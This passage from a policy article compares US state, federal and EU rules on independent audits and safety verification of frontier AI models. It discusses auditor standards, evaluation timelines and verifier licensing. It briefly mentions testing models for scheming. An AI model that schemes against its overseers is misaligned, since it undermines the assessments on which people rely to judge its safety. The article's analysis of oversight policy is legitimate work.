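| California SB 813 | None for developers; state criteria by 2028 | Expertise in risks and methods; enough technical staff | Free of the assessed company's control; no pay tied to results | Organisation's yearly report on its methods and funding | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | Team with the necessary skills; no exam | No auditing of own work; 12-month gap for some former employees | Auditor's details; no duty to publish audits | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
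| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | Annual audit, starting within a year of enactment | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | Redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER bill, verification | Continuous assessment, with reports at least every six months | Federal licence | Independent of the AI industry | Redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million a day; verifier can lose its licence |
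| EU code | External tests of the most powerful models, with two exceptions | Expertise in the risk, testing experience and security | Evaluator independent of the developer | Reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where necessary | None in the code itself |
| White House accord | Work with an auditor or evaluator | Not defined | "Independent", not defined | No public report specified | None |

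### Does demand create good assessors?

Illinois is requiring audits in the hope that competent auditors will appear, while California is first setting up a register of auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in 2025 that the register was meant to identify reliable auditors in case the law later required audits. When the Illinois duty begins, California's agency only has to have its criteria ready, and the register may still be a year away. Developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without the help of either.

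Supporters of requiring assessments early can point to financial auditing. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, told California lawmakers that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. The history partly supports him. In 1933 and 1934, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, at a time when auditors had few agreed procedures. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors hadn't visited the warehouses because normal practice didn't require it. The profession soon made such checks standard, and it adopted general auditing standards about ten years after the scandal.

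Demand for audits came first, and standards followed only after a large fraud. Unlike AI assessors, though, accountants were already a licensed profession, and the warehouse goods they checked didn't change fundamentally every few months. Waiting for a failure before improving standards would also be much worse for AI, where the failure could be a biological attack.

Assessors also have little power to insist on good conditions without a law. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said assessors often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A law could set a minimum, though neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER bill does.

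There is less evidence that legal demand has already brought assessors money. METR and Vals AI announced that they had raised large sums in August 2026, soon after Illinois passed its law and the FRONTIER bill appeared, but they might have raised the money anyway.

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues found that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York City's audits of hiring tools seem to have had this problem. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replies that strong requirements can prevent tests done only for show. The two views are compatible, since a stronger law than New York City's might have worked better.

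The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for a similar reason. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits, so it has an interest in delay. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless endorsed both California bills, which was fairly easy for them, since neither bill requires a developer to hire anyone. (OpenAI also supports the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER bill, which would cost it more.)

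The texts show that the standards are missing. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the accepted standards come from accountancy and don't explain how to judge a test for scheming. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Auditors will probably do what accountants do well, such as checking signatures, dates and records of decisions, but a careless auditor will call the developer safe on the basis of those checks.

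A lack of standards can also lead officials to refuse too many models. In June 2026, after an executive order had set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the federal government had in effect begun to license frontier models without telling anyone the requirements. Its author, a former White House staff member, predicted that officials who didn't know what counted as safe would answer "no" every time. That prediction was too gloomy, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September. But an official with no agreed test has good reason to fear approving a dangerous model more than delaying a harmless one. A verifier licensed under the FRONTIER bill would have less reason to fear approving a dangerous model, because it would have immunity, and might approve too many.

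The same essay argues that nobody can work out good safety practice without real-world experience. That is a reason not to wait for perfect standards, because assessors need to do assessments before they can write good standards.

If a law requires assessments, firms will probably start offering the kind it describes. Illinois describes a compliance audit, which large accountancy firms and consultancies should be able to provide by 2028, so it makes sense to require it now. Illinois could easily improve the audits by copying California's rule that auditors report what they didn't assess, and by letting officials read the unredacted reports.

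Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is different, because few people can test frontier models. The FRONTIER bill therefore delays the duty to have safeguards assessed until a year after the government licenses the first verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". But one small verifier with room for one client would start that year for every developer that already met the thresholds. If six developers needed a verifier and there was still only one a year later, five could be breaking the law with no way to comply. They would press the government to license somebody quickly, and it might lower its requirements. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether there are enough verifiers. It would be safer to make the duty depend on that report and start only when there are enough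 licensed verifiers for each developer to have a choice.
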